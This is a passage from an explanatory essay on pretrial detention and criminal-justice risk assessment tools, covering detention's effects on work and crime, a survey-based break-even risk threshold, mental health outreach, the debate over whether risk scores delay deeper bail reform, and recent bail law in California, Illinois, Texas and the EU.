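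The loss of work is large for people who had little to begin with. *The US Pretrial System* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021) reports that 32 percent of the people detained in the two counties had a formal job in the year before their arrest, and that their average formal income was $4,524. A separate study, whose abstract appears in Crimbrary's *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention* (2021), estimated that being in jail while a case is pending costs a person almost $30,000 in present value, which would be more than six years of that average income.

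Dobbie and colleagues traced the effect on jobs mainly to convictions, because by the third and fourth years all of the gain in employment was among people who had avoided a criminal record. *Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism* (2025), a study of about two decades of felony cases in Virginia, offers some support, finding that a felony conviction without a jail or prison sentence led to a lasting rise in reoffending. A few weeks in jail could therefore do harm for years if they lead to a guilty plea.

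### The crime that detention prevents

The same research contains the best argument for detention. Jailing 100 people whose detention judges disagree about would mean about 19 fewer of them were arrested again before their cases ended. That is a big reduction, and it would protect anyone those 19 people would have robbed or assaulted.

It is less clear how much of this is serious crime, because the figure counts a shoplifting arrest the same as an arrest for a stabbing. Dobbie and Yang cite national data from 2009 showing that 16 percent of people released while facing felony charges in large counties were arrested again within a year, about half of them for felonies. If the same split applied here, detention would prevent felony arrests for nine or ten of the 100 people, including arrests for theft and drug offences.

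But detention also meant that about 12 more of the 100 would likely be arrested after their cases ended. Over two years, Dobbie and colleagues found no detectable effect on the chance of any new arrest. The 19 and the 12 don't cancel exactly, probably because a person arrested both before and after the case ended counts only once in the two-year total. Dobbie and Yang report that another study, of felony cases in New York City, found that the later increase offset only part of the earlier reduction. Detention there may well have prevented some crime on balance.

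By contrast, a 2025 study found that holding people for more than a week, rather than a day or less, raised their odds of missing court or being arrested by roughly 50 percent. The study is listed in *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2025*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR). It is weaker evidence than the studies of judges, because people held for more than a week may differ from those released within a day in ways that the records don't show.

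The evidence is weakest for the most dangerous defendants. Only about 13 percent of the people in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade were close calls, and they were much more likely than others to face misdemeanor or nonviolent charges. The results apply well to Doyle, whom police accuse of stealing tools, but hardly at all to a man who has threatened to kill his former partner, since nearly every judge would jail him.

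Changes in the law provide some evidence about wider groups of defendants. A study of New Jersey's bail reform, described by APPR, found no significant change over three years in killings of women by intimate partners or in killings of women overall. Such killings are rare, so the study could have missed a modest increase. In Harris County, Texas, the share of misdemeanor defendants jailed before trial fell from over 60 percent to about 10 percent, while the rate of repeat arrests stayed at around 23 percent. Guilty pleas also fell, from 68 percent of cases in 2015 to 24 percent in 2023. That drop fits the research on pleas, though other changes in the county probably contributed.

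Dobbie and colleagues combined their estimates into a partial cost-benefit calculation, which covered the costs of running jails, finding people who miss court, and later crime, along with defendants' lost earnings and benefits. The net benefit of releasing a defendant whose case was a close call was $55,143 to $99,124. The calculation leaves out the loss of freedom itself and any general deterrence, meaning crimes that other people don't commit because they fear being jailed.

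### Asking people to choose between jail and crime

In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson tried to measure that last item. They start from the Supreme Court's position in *Salerno* that the government may detain someone before trial if its interest in safety outweighs the person's interest in liberty. They read this to require that detention prevent more harm than it causes. They argue that the harm to the person in jail must count in full because the law forbids punishment before conviction.

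Economists usually put a price on such harms by asking what people would pay to avoid them, but a rich person can offer more than a poor one. Stevenson and Mayson instead asked people to compare jail and crime directly, in a survey Stevenson described on the University of Virginia School of Law's podcast *Common Law* (S4 Ep 7). Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime. They then chose between, for example, a month in jail and a burglary. If they chose jail, the next question offered a longer stay. Finally, they said how much time in jail would be as bad as the crime. Stevenson and Mayson asked respondents about themselves because they expected people to care less about a stranger's suffering in jail.

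The median respondent thought one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, an article in The Appeal by the same two scholars, adds that nearly a third of respondents had been incarcerated or had a loved one who had been, and that this group's median answers were almost identical to everyone else's.

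### The break-even risk

These answers can be turned into a threshold. Detention breaks even when the harm of the crimes it prevents equals the harm of the time in jail. Measuring both in days of jail, the median answers give:

30 × assaults prevented + 3 × robberies prevented + 1 × burglaries prevented = days in jail

Each "prevented" figure is the expected number of crimes the person would have committed during the detention. Suppose Doyle, if released for 30 days, would have a 40 percent chance of committing a burglary, a 5 percent chance of a robbery and a 2 percent chance of a serious assault. Jailing him for those 30 days would prevent harm worth 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.6 = 1.15 days and impose harm worth 30 days.

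To justify jailing someone for a month by the risk of assault alone, a judge would have to be certain that the person would otherwise commit an assault. Two weeks in jail would require about a 50 percent chance. Shorter detention requires a lower probability only because there is less time for the crime to happen.

The risks that existing tools identify are far below this threshold. In a validation study of COMPAS that Stevenson and Mayson cite, 2.5 percent of people in the highest risk group had a new arrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such arrest. If each arrest represented one serious assault, the detention would do 40 times as much harm as it prevented. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing risk assessment tool can identify people who warrant detention.

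The survey also estimates how the harm of jail compares with the harm of crime, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues' cutoff requires but they don't provide. If a month in jail is as bad as a violent crime, their best policy is to jail someone for a month only if that person would otherwise be certain to commit a violent crime.

### Testing the threshold

The conclusion holds even if we count the harm of jail only for people who would not have committed a crime, as Long's formula does. The cutoff for a month in jail then falls from 100 to 50 percent, which is still 20 times the risk in the COMPAS group.

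A court could also give less weight to the suffering of everyone it detains, reasoning that most of them are probably guilty of something. To justify jailing the COMPAS group for a month, it would have to treat a defendant's suffering as one-fortieth as important as a victim's. A discount that steep is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. Stevenson and Mayson think courts discount defendants' welfare in practice, and they concede that some discount seems fair when a person has credibly threatened somebody.

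Time in jail may do less harm if it counts towards a long sentence that the person goes on to serve. But APPR describes a review of cases in a New Mexico court that uses the PSA, where people detained as dangerous spent an average of four months in jail. Of these people, 43 percent had their cases dismissed, so they had no sentence for the time to count towards.

Arrests also miss many crimes. If police made an arrest for only one violent offence in four, the true monthly risk in the COMPAS group would be about 10 percent instead of 2.5 percent. That is still well below the risk that could justify detention, and many violent offences are less serious than the assault in the survey.

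The conclusion depends more on whose answers count. *Visualizing Relative Harm and Detention* (Carter, 2021) reproduces the spread of answers from the survey, and the last column below follows from that spread.

| Respondent's place in the ranking | Jail time as bad as a serious assault | Assault risk needed to justify a month in jail |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1 day | no risk is high enough |
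| 25th percentile | 5 days | no risk is high enough |
| Median | 1 month | 100% |
| 75th percentile | 6 months | 17% |
| 90th percentile | 3.5 years | 2.4% |

For people at the 90th percentile, who fear assault most relative to jail, the COMPAS group is just risky enough to justify detention. Averaging the responses wouldn't settle the threshold. By a rough calculation from these five rows, respondents on average consider an assault as bad as about nine months in jail, which would put the threshold near 11 percent. But by the same rows, a month in jail is on average as bad as about seven assaults. The two averages conflict because each gives the most weight to extreme answers at a different end of the range. The median avoids this problem and has a democratic interpretation, since at least half of the respondents would reject any lower threshold.

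Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, which Stevenson and Mayson wrote with two scholars who had developed the same method separately, describes other weaknesses. People may be bad at imagining jail or an assault. The survey leaves out harm to families and neighbourhoods, which both crime and jail can cause. The other two scholars found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, whereas Stevenson and Mayson found no significant difference by gender. The order of the questions could also affect the answers, because someone just asked about a month in jail may give an answer close to a month.

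A more important limit is that the survey covered burglary, robbery and nonsexual assault, but not rape or murder. Suppose people thought that being murdered was as bad as 50 years (600 months) in jail. A month's detention would then do as much harm as it prevents if the risk of murder were 1 in 600, or about 0.17 percent. A judge who knows that a defendant has bought a gun and threatened his former partner may reasonably believe the risk is higher than that. So the claim that no tool can justify detention is well supported for the crimes in the survey, but not for murder. Even then, the judge would be relying on the threat and the gun, which are not among the PSA's nine factors.

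The calculation also leaves out missed court dates, since Stevenson and Mayson set flight risk aside. And it assumes that later crime doesn't offset the crime that detention prevents. If detention leads to as much crime later as it prevents now, as the two-year results for close calls suggest, it has little or no benefit to weigh against the time in jail.

### Reminders and other conditions

Dobbie and colleagues concluded that the main drawback of release is missed court dates, which are also the easiest problem to solve without jail. In the 2009 data, 17 percent of released felony defendants missed a court date, but only 3 percent were still missing a year after their release. Dobbie and Yang cite 2020 research by Fishbane, Ouss and Shah showing that cheap text message reminders can greatly reduce missed appearances.

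A 2025 survey that APPR summarises asked people jailed on a warrant for missing court, in a Kentucky county and a Utah county, why they hadn't appeared. Most gave several reasons, but among those who gave only one, 32 percent hadn't known about the date, 19 percent had forgotten it and 28 percent had no transport. A text message could help the first two groups, but the third would need a bus pass or a ride. People facing more serious charges were more likely to say they had stayed away on purpose, so reminders will probably be least effective in the cases that most worry judges.

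Other alternatives to jail can do harm. One study on APPR's list compared 291 people whom courts had ordered to take drug tests before trial with 748 similar people who had no such order. Those who took the tests were half as likely to complete supervision and more likely to be arrested on new charges. Another study found that judges in Cook County, Illinois, imposed restrictive conditions more often after the county told them in 2017 to set affordable bail. It also found that being Black was one of the strongest predictors of having to wear an electronic monitor. A county that replaces jail with supervision therefore needs to measure the harm of supervision too.

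### Mental health outreach in Johnson County

Johnson County, Kansas, tested a use of prediction that resembles what Barabas and her colleagues proposed in *Interventions over Predictions*. In *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest on records from the county's jail, police, ambulance service and mental health centre. It predicted which people who had left jail in the past three years would return within a year. In a test on past data, 82 of the 100 people with the highest scores returned to jail within a year.

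A high score led to an offer of help from the county's mobile crisis team, which could contact 100 additional people a month, first by phone and then at their door. The trial covered residents with a history of mental health or substance use problems and randomly assigned them to outreach or a comparison group. Each month the team received 40 names from the top of the risk ranking, 40 from the middle and 20 from the bottom, without knowing which names came from which part. Rodolfa and colleagues wanted to find out who benefits from outreach, because the people most likely to return to jail might also be the hardest to help.

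The results for the high-risk group were the most encouraging:

| Outcome within a year | Comparison group | Estimated effect of outreach | Chance of a gap this large if outreach did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the mental health centre | 16% | +10.8 points | 0.2% |
| Any arrest in the two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points | 10% |
| Returned to jail | 51% | −3.7 points | 41% |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 | 8% |

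The increase in treatment is well established, and it is impressive given that the figures include people the team never reached. The effects on arrests and jail could easily be due to chance, and the effects on people with lower scores were small and inconsistent. The paper also lists 508 people in the high-risk group in its table of sample sizes but 1,009 in its text, and the pandemic disrupted both the outreach and the jail. If the 12-day reduction in jail time is real, though, the benefit is considerable, because the median answers in Stevenson and Mayson's survey imply that sparing someone 12 days in jail is worth as much as sparing them four robberies.

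A false positive here leads only to an unnecessary phone call, so the program doesn't need a break-even risk. Fairness matters in a different way, because the people who lose out are those who need help but don't get a high score. In related work, the researchers found that, among people who later returned to jail, the model picked white people at a 50 percent higher rate than nonwhite people. They could close this gap by setting a separate cutoff for each group, without making the list less accurate overall.

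The danger is that someone could use the same list for another purpose, as Louisiana did with its TIGER scores. A prosecutor would find it useful to know that a defendant had an 80 percent chance of returning to jail. The researchers worked under strict agreements about how the records could be used, and a county that copies the program would also need to keep the scores out of court.

### What former prisoners asked for

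In *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole*, Savage, Nava and colleagues (2026) asked 31 men who had been through California's parole process what technology they would have wanted. The men had served a median of 17 years, and 22 were Hispanic. One of the researchers had spent more than 25 years in the state's prisons. The team mailed paper questionnaires so that the men could answer at their own pace, since recalling a parole hearing can be distressing.

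Many prisoners said the board might conclude that they hadn't changed if they spoke the way commissioners expected a prisoner to speak, but might see them as manipulative if they sounded educated. They also had trouble with ideas such as "insight", which the board expected them to show but nobody had explained. They tried to work out what the board wanted by reading old transcripts, questioning men who had just had hearings, and compiling profiles of individual commissioners.

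The tools they wanted would help with this work. One man proposed an app to collect certificates and other evidence of progress. Another wanted AI to sort such evidence under the board's own criteria and indicate when he had met them. A commissioner who still refused parole would then have to, in a third man's words, "clearly articulate why". The AI's assessment would come close to a score, but unlike a TIGER rating, it would rise with a prisoner's own efforts. Others suggested practice questions, an online forum for mock hearings, a list of employers willing to hire people with felony convictions, and Spanish forms for prisoners' families.

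Savage and colleagues stress that the men did not imagine using technology to dismantle prisons. But the questionnaire was largely about preparing for parole, and everyone who answered had eventually been released. People still in prison after being refused parole several times might ask for something else.

The researchers recommend building the tools for families, perhaps as a browser extension, because prisons usually have to approve anything prisoners use and could turn it against them. Families already find housing, gather letters of support and contact employers, usually without pay or guidance. But such tools would do little for a prisoner with nobody outside to help. One of the men pointed out that a prisoner in that position already goes into the hearing at a complete disadvantage.

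## Whether better tools delay deeper change

The former prisoners in that California study wanted help with parole hearings as they are now. An abolitionist might worry that such help makes the hearings more bearable and therefore more likely to continue. Critics of risk scores go further, arguing that a fair-looking score makes it seem reasonable to jail people before trial, and that introducing one uses up the public's willingness to change anything else. Defenders answer that places which refuse the tools are usually left with cash bail and unaided judges.

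### What each side predicts

Green sets out the critics' argument most fully. By the 2010s, campaigns over racism and cash bail had put American courts under pressure, and officials needed to show that their decisions were neutral. Risk scores help them do this, and probation officers have told researchers that scores make their decisions easier to defend. The scores address the visible fault of inconsistent or prejudiced judging but leave in place the assumption that a risky defendant belongs in jail.

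Green calls this "losing by winning", a phrase from legal scholars who thought that winning individual rights could make deeper social change harder. One of their examples is the right to a lawyer, which can make an unjust sentence look legitimate because the trial followed fair rules. Green adds that even a tool with no effect on jailing may make the courts seem fairer and make people less willing to pursue further change.

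If he is right, places that adopt a tool should afterwards do less to reduce jailing than similar places that don't, and their residents should grow more comfortable with jailing people for what they might do. Places that refuse a tool should keep pressing for change and eventually get something better.

Defenders compare the tools with the system that people already face. In the National Association for Public Defense's *Joint Statement in Support of the Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, defence lawyers' groups pointed out that courts had historically detained Black people at five times the rate of white people, and set higher bail for them. They argued that concerns about bias should shape how courts use the tools but not deter courts from using them. In 2017 the senators Kamala Harris, a Democrat, and Rand Paul, a Republican, also backed the tools, proposing a bill to replace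 money bail with risk assessment. Defenders expect money bail to remain if the tools are rejected, and see adopting them as a step that reformers can build on.

### How long a delay would matter

Both predictions could be true, since refusing a tool might leave people in jail now and still lead to a better law later. Suppose a state has 10,000 people in jail awaiting trial. A law based on a risk tool would cut that number to 9,000 immediately, and a deeper reform would cut it to 5,000. The table shows the total time people would spend in jail over ten years.

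| What happens | Total years spent in jail |
|---|---|
| State refuses the tool, deeper reform comes after 5 years | 75,000 |
| State adopts the tool, deeper reform still comes after 5 years | 70,000 |
| State adopts the tool, deeper reform comes after 7 years | 78,000 |
| State adopts the tool, deeper reform never comes | 90,000 |
| State refuses the tool, deeper reform never comes | 100,000 |

Adopting the tool saves 5,000 years of jail time in the first five years, and each year of delay to the deeper reform then adds 4,000. A delay of 15 months would cancel the benefit. If the tool cut the jail population to 6,000, which is close to what the New York bail simulation projected, the delay would have to last 20 years to do so. The tools' small effects in practice therefore support the critics' argument, because a short delay is enough to cancel a small gain. But if the deeper reform was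 never coming, refusing the tool is the worst choice in the table.

### Reformers who changed their minds

In July 2018 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, in *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*, announced a shared statement against adopting risk assessment tools as a substitute for ending money bail. The signatories wanted courts to release most accused people without a risk score. They also listed safeguards for places that used the tools anyway, including a rule that a tool should never recommend detention.

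The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now Arnold Ventures, had paid for the PSA. The foundation (2018) replied that it shared several of the coalition's goals, including limited use of detention, and that the tools were a valuable part of a larger effort to reduce unjust jailing.

In February 2020, after years of encouraging courts to adopt the tools, the Pretrial Justice Institute wrote in its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* that it had been wrong. Its staff had expected judges to release more people once the data showed how rarely released defendants caused trouble. Some places released many more people, but many didn't, and racial disparities persisted in both. The institute concluded that success had depended on officials' commitment to jailing fewer people, and on practical help such as transport and treatment. It had always opposed using scores to decide who is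 detained, and it now also opposed using them to set curfews, drug tests or electronic monitoring.

The institute's account supports Green's claim that a tool guarantees nothing, but it gives mixed evidence on whether the tools delayed deeper change. The staff admitted that they had heard the objections about three years earlier and had been too focused on fighting the existing system to listen. Promoting the tools took up the institute's attention for a time, but it then moved on to more ambitious demands.

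In the same month, by contrast, NAPSA (2020), the association of pretrial agencies, revised its national standards to recommend the tools, while also calling for a ban on money as a condition of release. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2022) defended the tools after fears of increased detention had led prominent organisations to reverse their positions. Defenders of pretrial tools can also be severe critics of what a state does to its prisoners. James Austin, for example, is the analyst who expects Louisiana's prison population almost to double.

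### California's Proposition 25

California came closest to voting directly on the question. *California Could End Cash Bail. But is This Alternative Any Better?* (White, 2020) traces the law back to SB 10, a bill legislators introduced in December 2016. It would have required judges to release most people charged with nonviolent crimes, and created independent agencies to help them get to court. Human Rights Watch and the ACLU of Southern California were among its supporters.

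Legislators then rewrote it. The final version ended cash bail but required every county to use a risk assessment tool, whose scores judges could override. Several original supporters withdrew. Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill in August 2018, but the bail industry forced a referendum before the law could take effect. The referendum appeared on the November 2020 ballot as Proposition 25, and a "yes" vote would keep the law.

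People disagreed about what the law would do. California Policy Lab's *Proposition 25's Predicted Impact in San Francisco and Sonoma Counties* describes it as requiring release unless detention was necessary. Phil Telfeyan of Equal Justice Under Law, a legal group that had withdrawn its support, thought it did the opposite, because judges could detain anyone they believed should be detained. The law's effect would also have depended heavily on where officials set the cutoffs for high risk, which *The Institutional Life of Algorithmic Risk Assessment* (Solow-Niederman, Choi and Van den Broeck, 2019) identifies as one of the law's technical problems.

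The JusticeLA coalition, which included abolitionist groups, campaigned for a "no" vote. In a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2020), the coalition said it also opposed money bail, but that SB 10 had "simply removed the payment option" and left people with no way out of jail. It objected to the money that probation departments would receive for scoring and supervising people. It wanted to limit pretrial jail to people accused of the most serious crimes and shown at a full hearing to threaten another person.

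The bail industry was spending millions on the same side to keep cash bail. John Arnold and his political action committee gave the "yes" campaign $5.5 million. Arnold's foundation funded the PSA. Entities affiliated with former Microsoft chief executive Steve Ballmer and his wife Connie gave the campaign another $6 million.

White reported two opposite predictions. John Raphling of Human Rights Watch expected a "yes" vote to leave California stuck with the new system for at least a generation. Sam Lewis, who runs the Anti-Recidivism Coalition, also disliked the tools but supported the law. He thought that if cash bail survived this vote, it would probably not end in his lifetime.

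Voters rejected the law by 55 to 45 percent, KPBS reported, and cash bail stayed. The court ruling in *Humphrey* came a few months later, but a 2024 UCLA study found no evidence that it had reduced the number of people in jail before trial or the time they spent there, according to The Marshall Project (2026). La Defensa, the court-watching group whose findings Hernández reported, had signed the JusticeLA statement. Five years after the vote, its volunteers were still recording cases in which judges set bail without considering whether people could pay.

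By 2025 all 58 of California's trial courts used the tools anyway, so the state had both cash bail and risk scores, which neither reform camp had wanted. This outcome is the best evidence for the defenders' warning about refusal.

Lewis now looks too pessimistic, because in April 2026 the California Supreme Court restricted both unaffordable bail and detention without bail in its Kowalczyk ruling. Kowalczyk, the man with the six credit cards, had spent six months in jail before he pleaded guilty, according to Prison Policy Initiative's *The California Supreme Court puts on the record the best arguments*.

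Opponents of SB 10 can't take much credit for the ruling. It interprets the state constitution, so a defendant could presumably have used the same argument to limit detention under SB 10. If the law had taken effect, California might have reached a similar point, having ended cash bail five years earlier. The vote is also a poor guide to public opinion, because people voted "no" both when they thought the law too harsh and when they thought it too lenient.

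### Recommendations that officials tightened

Critics also worry about what happens after a place adopts a tool. New Jersey's rule for gun charges and the altered immigration software both recommended detention regardless of the person's risk, but the tools that produced these recommendations were still called risk assessments. These cases are the clearest support for the idea that a score can make jailing look scientific.

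Officials can also make pretrial release harder to get without using risk scores. In 2021 Texas passed a law requiring people accused of violent crimes to pay cash to get out of jail. The main difference with a tool is that officials can sometimes change what happens to thousands of people without a public vote, by editing the table that turns scores into recommendations. A legislature could reduce that danger by requiring officials to publish and justify any change to the table. New Jersey's changes left its near-abolition of cash bail in place, so they made the reform somewhat harsher rather than ending it.

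### Illinois ends cash bail

In September 2023 Illinois became the first state to end cash bail completely, and it did not replace bail with a risk score. Judges must presume that a defendant will be released. Prosecutors can request a detention hearing only for certain charges, and they must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant is dangerous or likely to flee and that no condition of release would be enough. Judges may consult a validated risk tool, but a score can't be the sole reason for detention.

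Researchers at Loyola University Chicago studied the first year after Illinois ended cash bail. The number of people in jail before trial fell by about 14 percent in Cook County and other urban areas, and by 25 percent in rural areas. The share of defendants with a warrant for missing court fell from 17 to 15 percent. These are before-and-after figures, so other changes may have contributed, but they don't fit the prediction that ending cash bail without relying on risk scores would lead to many more missed hearings.

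Illinois is evidence against the strong version of each argument. The state went further than SB 10 without making every court adopt a tool. But Cook County had used the PSA for years before the state passed its law, and this didn't stop campaigners from winning a deeper reform. The law also allows judges to jail people for what they might do, which suggests that preventive detention can be respectable without statistics.

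### Europe's partial ban

The European Union's AI Act has banned one kind of crime prediction since 2 February 2025. It forbids anyone to sell, put into service or use an AI system that assesses or predicts a person's risk of committing a crime *solely* by profiling them or assessing their personality. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by their behaviour or location.

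The Act's ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The Act also allows tools that combine profiling with other evidence, but regulates them as high-risk. A score based only on someone's nationality, address and personality test would be illegal. Catalonia's RisCanvi is regulated instead because it also draws on a prisoner's offences and staff assessments.

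An abolitionist could say that the ban repeats the problem by implying that the remaining tools are acceptable. The ban limits what a prediction may be based on, but not how long a court may hold someone because of that prediction.

### Cashless bail in 2025 and 2026

American politics has since turned against releasing people without payment. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order threatening to withhold federal money from places that use cashless bail. The next day Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, asked a federal judge to end the Harris County settlement that lets most people charged with misdemeanors go home without paying. *Harris County's cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that Paxton cited the state's 2021 law and another from 2025 that restricts cashless release. Four of the county's own judges joined the request. In October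 2026 the federal judge, Lee Rosenthal, denied it because it came too late. The ruling keeps the policy in place for now but does not decide whether those state laws override it.

ABC7 San Francisco's *CA ruling making it difficult to keep repeat nonviolent offenders in custody* (2026) reports that San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins criticised the Kowalczyk ruling, arguing that it could free more people accused of nonviolent crimes. She pointed to a man who was accused of torturing a kitten and missed court after his release.

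Defenders of the tools now want them used with more safeguards. *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes that states require a validated tool at the earliest bail decision and stop setting bail from a list of charges. It recommends that courts never detain someone on the score alone and that they keep checking the score's accuracy. It also recommends asking what help a defendant needs, such as housing or a ride to court.

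These fights are mostly about whether people should have to pay for release, and scores play a small part. One frightening case can still make release much harder to defend, as it did in New Jersey, which suggests that a fair-looking score reassures the public less than critics fear. Scores may do more to reassure judges, who in Kentucky seem to have valued a recommendation for the political cover it gave them. The backlash also makes refusing a tool riskier in some states than in others. A campaign that defeats a tool in Texas today is more likely to get stricter cash bail than a law like the one in Illinois.

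### Krishnamurthi's case against relying on resistance

In the 2025 law review article *Criminal Justice In the Data State*, Krishnamurthi calls the effort to keep AI out of criminal law the "strategy of resistance". He shares many of the concerns behind it but gives three reasons not to depend on it. Prediction might do more good than harm. Even if it doesn't, people fear crime so much that they will probably accept it anyway. And AI is entering so much ordinary software that officials may be unable to keep it out of their work.

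He sets a demanding test for whether prediction is worth having. Added up over every case, it must satisfy

Σ [(b₁ − b₀) − (h₁ − h₀)] > 0

where b is the benefit of preventing crime, h is the harm from errors and intrusions, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the system with prediction and the present one. A lower error rate is not enough to pass. If officials now make mistakes about 10 percent of 1,000 people, they wrong 100. Software that is wrong about only 8 percent, but that they apply to 10,000 people, would wrong 800.

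The easiest way to pass the test is to make each intervention milder. Krishnamurthi proposes that if software predicts an assault, the state should send a team, which might include a therapist and a social worker, to stop the assault and then let the person go. Police would no longer need traffic stops as an excuse to look for drugs, and legislators could repeal offences such as conspiracy. He presents this as a challenge to the technology's promoters. Prison becomes unnecessary if predictions are good enough to prevent crime, and the public will notice if they aren't because crime will continue.

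The first half of his argument has some support, since the tools spread in California even after voters rejected them. His claim that AI is inevitable is weaker. A parole board's word processor may well contain AI, but a legislature can bar the board from using a risk score, just as Pennsylvania's sentencing commission withheld forecasts of violence from judges.

Krishnamurthi's proposal is also in tension with his second reason. If voters are so afraid of crime that they would accept a biased and inaccurate system, they seem unlikely to let a man go home after police stop him from burning down a building. Louisiana's use of its TIGER scores gives reason for caution here. Krishnamurthi recognises that he may be wrong about where things are heading, and he wants people to keep resisting while they develop his alternative.

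### What would test the claim

Narayanan concedes that the claim about delay is "hard to test empirically". His most suggestive evidence comes from hiring, where companies that sell software for screening job applicants got good publicity from bias audits while avoiding independent checks of whether their products could predict job performance at all. This shows that a narrow test can help a company avoid harder questions about its product, but a company protecting its sales is a different case from a state deciding how many people to jail.

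Simply comparing states that use risk tools with states that don't would be misleading. Places that adopt the tools often already want to jail fewer people, so they may pass more reforms afterwards even if the tools delay reform. Researchers could instead compare places where a proposal to adopt a tool narrowly passed with places where one narrowly failed. They would need to follow both groups for perhaps ten years, recording laws, budgets, lawsuits and ballot measures on detention, as well as the jail population. There may be too few close votes for a precise answer, but even a rough estimate of the delay would be useful, because 15 months was enough to matter in the example above.

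An experiment could test part of the claim much sooner. Researchers could give two random groups of voters the same description of a county jail, including the number of people in it and the local crime rate. One group would read that judges decide whom to hold, and the other that judges use a score that has passed a fairness audit. Both would then say whether the county should hold fewer people. If Green is right, support for holding fewer people should be lower in the group that reads about the score. Researchers could repeat the experiment with legislators and judges, who more directly influence who stays in jail.
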